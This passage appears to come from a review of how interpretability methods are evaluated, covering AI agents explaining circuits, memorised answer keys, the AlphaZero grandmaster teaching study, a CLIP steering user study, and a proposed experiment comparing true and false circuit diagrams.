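Some disagreements came from errors in the reference answers. An earlier paper had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an agent that described the head more accurately than the paper would have lost points.

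The models had also already seen some of the answers. Claude could list the heads in the name-completion circuit and their roles when asked, without running any experiments, and GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having seen them too. This would have been easy to miss, because the agent's analysis didn't mention any prior exposure to the task, mostly used its own wording and still contained mistakes. For another task, Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one.

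Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing scrambled results into its experimental results. Its scores hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, and then fell substantially. Memory alone therefore can't explain its performance, but it may have helped when the results were only moderately noisy.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check a grouping of heads without knowing the correct one. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. They used this to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The experts had evidently found some real structure, though only a little in one task. The check doesn't test whether the descriptions of the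 groups are accurate.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs, which avoids relying on answer keys that agents may have memorised or that may be wrong. The programs specify what each of the 163 components should do. The best agent chose the correct role from five general options for 79% of components, but no agent averaged more than 0.59 out of 1 for its detailed descriptions. Two people scored a sample of these descriptions and agreed well with the language models that had judged them (a kappa of 0.76). They compared each description with the key, so the study measures whether descriptions are correct but does not test whether they would help a reader predict anything.

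### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability by what it enables people to do, and one of their examples with demonstrated results is a chess study. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

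A concept in this study is a direction $v$ in the network's activations, much like a feature. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game and chooses one. The researchers looked for the sparsest direction on which the chosen continuation always scores at least as high as a rejected one:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

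Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and rejected continuations. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped concepts that activations from human games could explain as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

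Each grandmaster first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
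| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and the puzzles were hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. With that standard error, the gain would be significant at about $p = 0.02$ at best, and a simpler test that only compares the number of rises and falls gives $p = 0.11$.

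The grandmaster study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned from the solutions that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, counterintuitive moves, and looked for such moves in the later puzzles without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players this strong are less susceptible to it.

In the study's experiment with AI students, some learned from positions that illustrated a concept and others from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The first group learned more, but they also got better at playing random positions, so part of the benefit was general. A similar control for people would have been to give other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and measure how much they improved. The results from the four grandmasters are good evidence that experts can learn something from positions chosen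 using a model's internal activations, but weak evidence that these players learned the 13 concepts.

### Correcting a model with sliders

Steering lets people act on a component directly. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a web page listing the SAE features that most influenced CLIP's answer for a picture. Each feature had a description, example images and a slider $m$ that changed its activation from $a$ to $a(1+m)$. Setting $m$ to −1 turned the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubled its activation.

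Participants worked on two known faults. In one, text written on a picture made CLIP misidentify what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made CLIP predict a lower-status job. For each fault, participants first studied the features without sliders and then received them.

All eight participants corrected both faults. All eight had recognised the gender bias, and seven had recognised the problem with text. The eighth corrected the text fault on the fourth attempt without having recognised the problem or the feature responsible. Only one participant understood what the slider did. People can therefore correct a prediction without an accurate idea of the mechanism, at least when they can see the result of each attempt immediately.

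Participants averaged 2.1 attempts on the text fault and 1.5 on the gender bias, but they all did the tasks in that order, and most found the second easier. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that the success rate can't be used to compare tools because every participant succeeded. Both faults were also visible in the pictures. A comparison group with the same sliders but shuffled descriptions and example images would have shown how much people relied on understanding the features and how much on trial and error.

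Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of steering that measured outcomes for users. In one, 12 people tried a tool for exploring features of language models, and the evaluation focused on its usability. In the other, 190 people rated the emotion in steered text. Those ratings show whether readers notice the effect of steering, but not whether they understand the component behind it.

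### What a direct test would need

Barez and colleagues propose measuring accuracy with an explanation minus accuracy without it, which would also work for circuits. Some researchers already calculate this difference for explanations of a model's outputs, with AI models in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without them, and compares how well each predicts the model being explained. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a language model predict answers to altered questions, and reports that fluent explanations do not necessarily improve its predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models in this role can make predictions without using the explanation.

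People can bypass an explanation as well, or do better merely because a diagram makes them think harder. A third group should therefore see a circuit that is plausible but false. Write $U$ for the gain over the group without an explanation:

$$U_{\text{true}} - U_{\text{false}} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{true circuit}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{false circuit})$$

The accuracy of the group that saw no explanation cancels out of this difference, but without that group researchers couldn't tell whether the true circuit helped people or the false one misled them.

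One of Khan and colleagues' small transformers would make a good first test, because its circuit is known. After each token, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the sequence "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The two circuits could be:

- True: part A marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, and part B averages the marks so far.
- False: part A counts the x's so far, and part B divides the count by the number of tokens so far.

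Both circuits give the same output for every sequence, so the experimenter has to alter a part to distinguish between them. Suppose the experimenter forces part A's output for the third token of "x a x x" to 0. In the true circuit, the marks become 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the last output falls to 2/4. In the false one, the last output depends only on the count at the fourth token, which is still 3, so the output stays at 3/4. The experimenter would ask participants to choose between the two values and run the altered model to get the correct answer.

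All three groups would study the same example sequences with their outputs for the same length of time. Two groups would also see a diagram, and the two diagrams should be equally long and clear. Participants should be lay people, since an expert might reject the false circuit on the grounds that part A is an MLP, which processes each token separately and so can't count by itself. They should get no feedback during the test. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

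| Group | New sequences | One part altered |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 85% | 50% |
| False circuit | 95% | 20% |
| True circuit | 95% | 80% |

Both diagrams have a utility of 10 points on new sequences, so a test using only new sequences would not distinguish the false circuit from the true one. On the altered model, the true circuit has a utility of 30 points and the false one has a utility of −30. People shown the false circuit must have understood and followed it to score 20%, which is far below chance.

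If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 50 people per group would give a standard error of about four points for the difference between two groups. That is precise enough to detect gaps this large, but only for one circuit. A general claim would need many circuits. The 84 circuits average fewer than two components, and the largest has ten, so most are too simple to test whether people can follow a long chain.

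The same design could work on a full-sized language model. Anyone who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas can predict the answer to the Dallas question without seeing a circuit, so most questions would have to involve a model with altered parts, such as one with the neurons for Texas switched off. The false diagram might connect Dallas directly to Austin. A full-sized model has no known program to serve as an answer key, so the researchers would first have to show by intervention that the direct route does not produce the answer.
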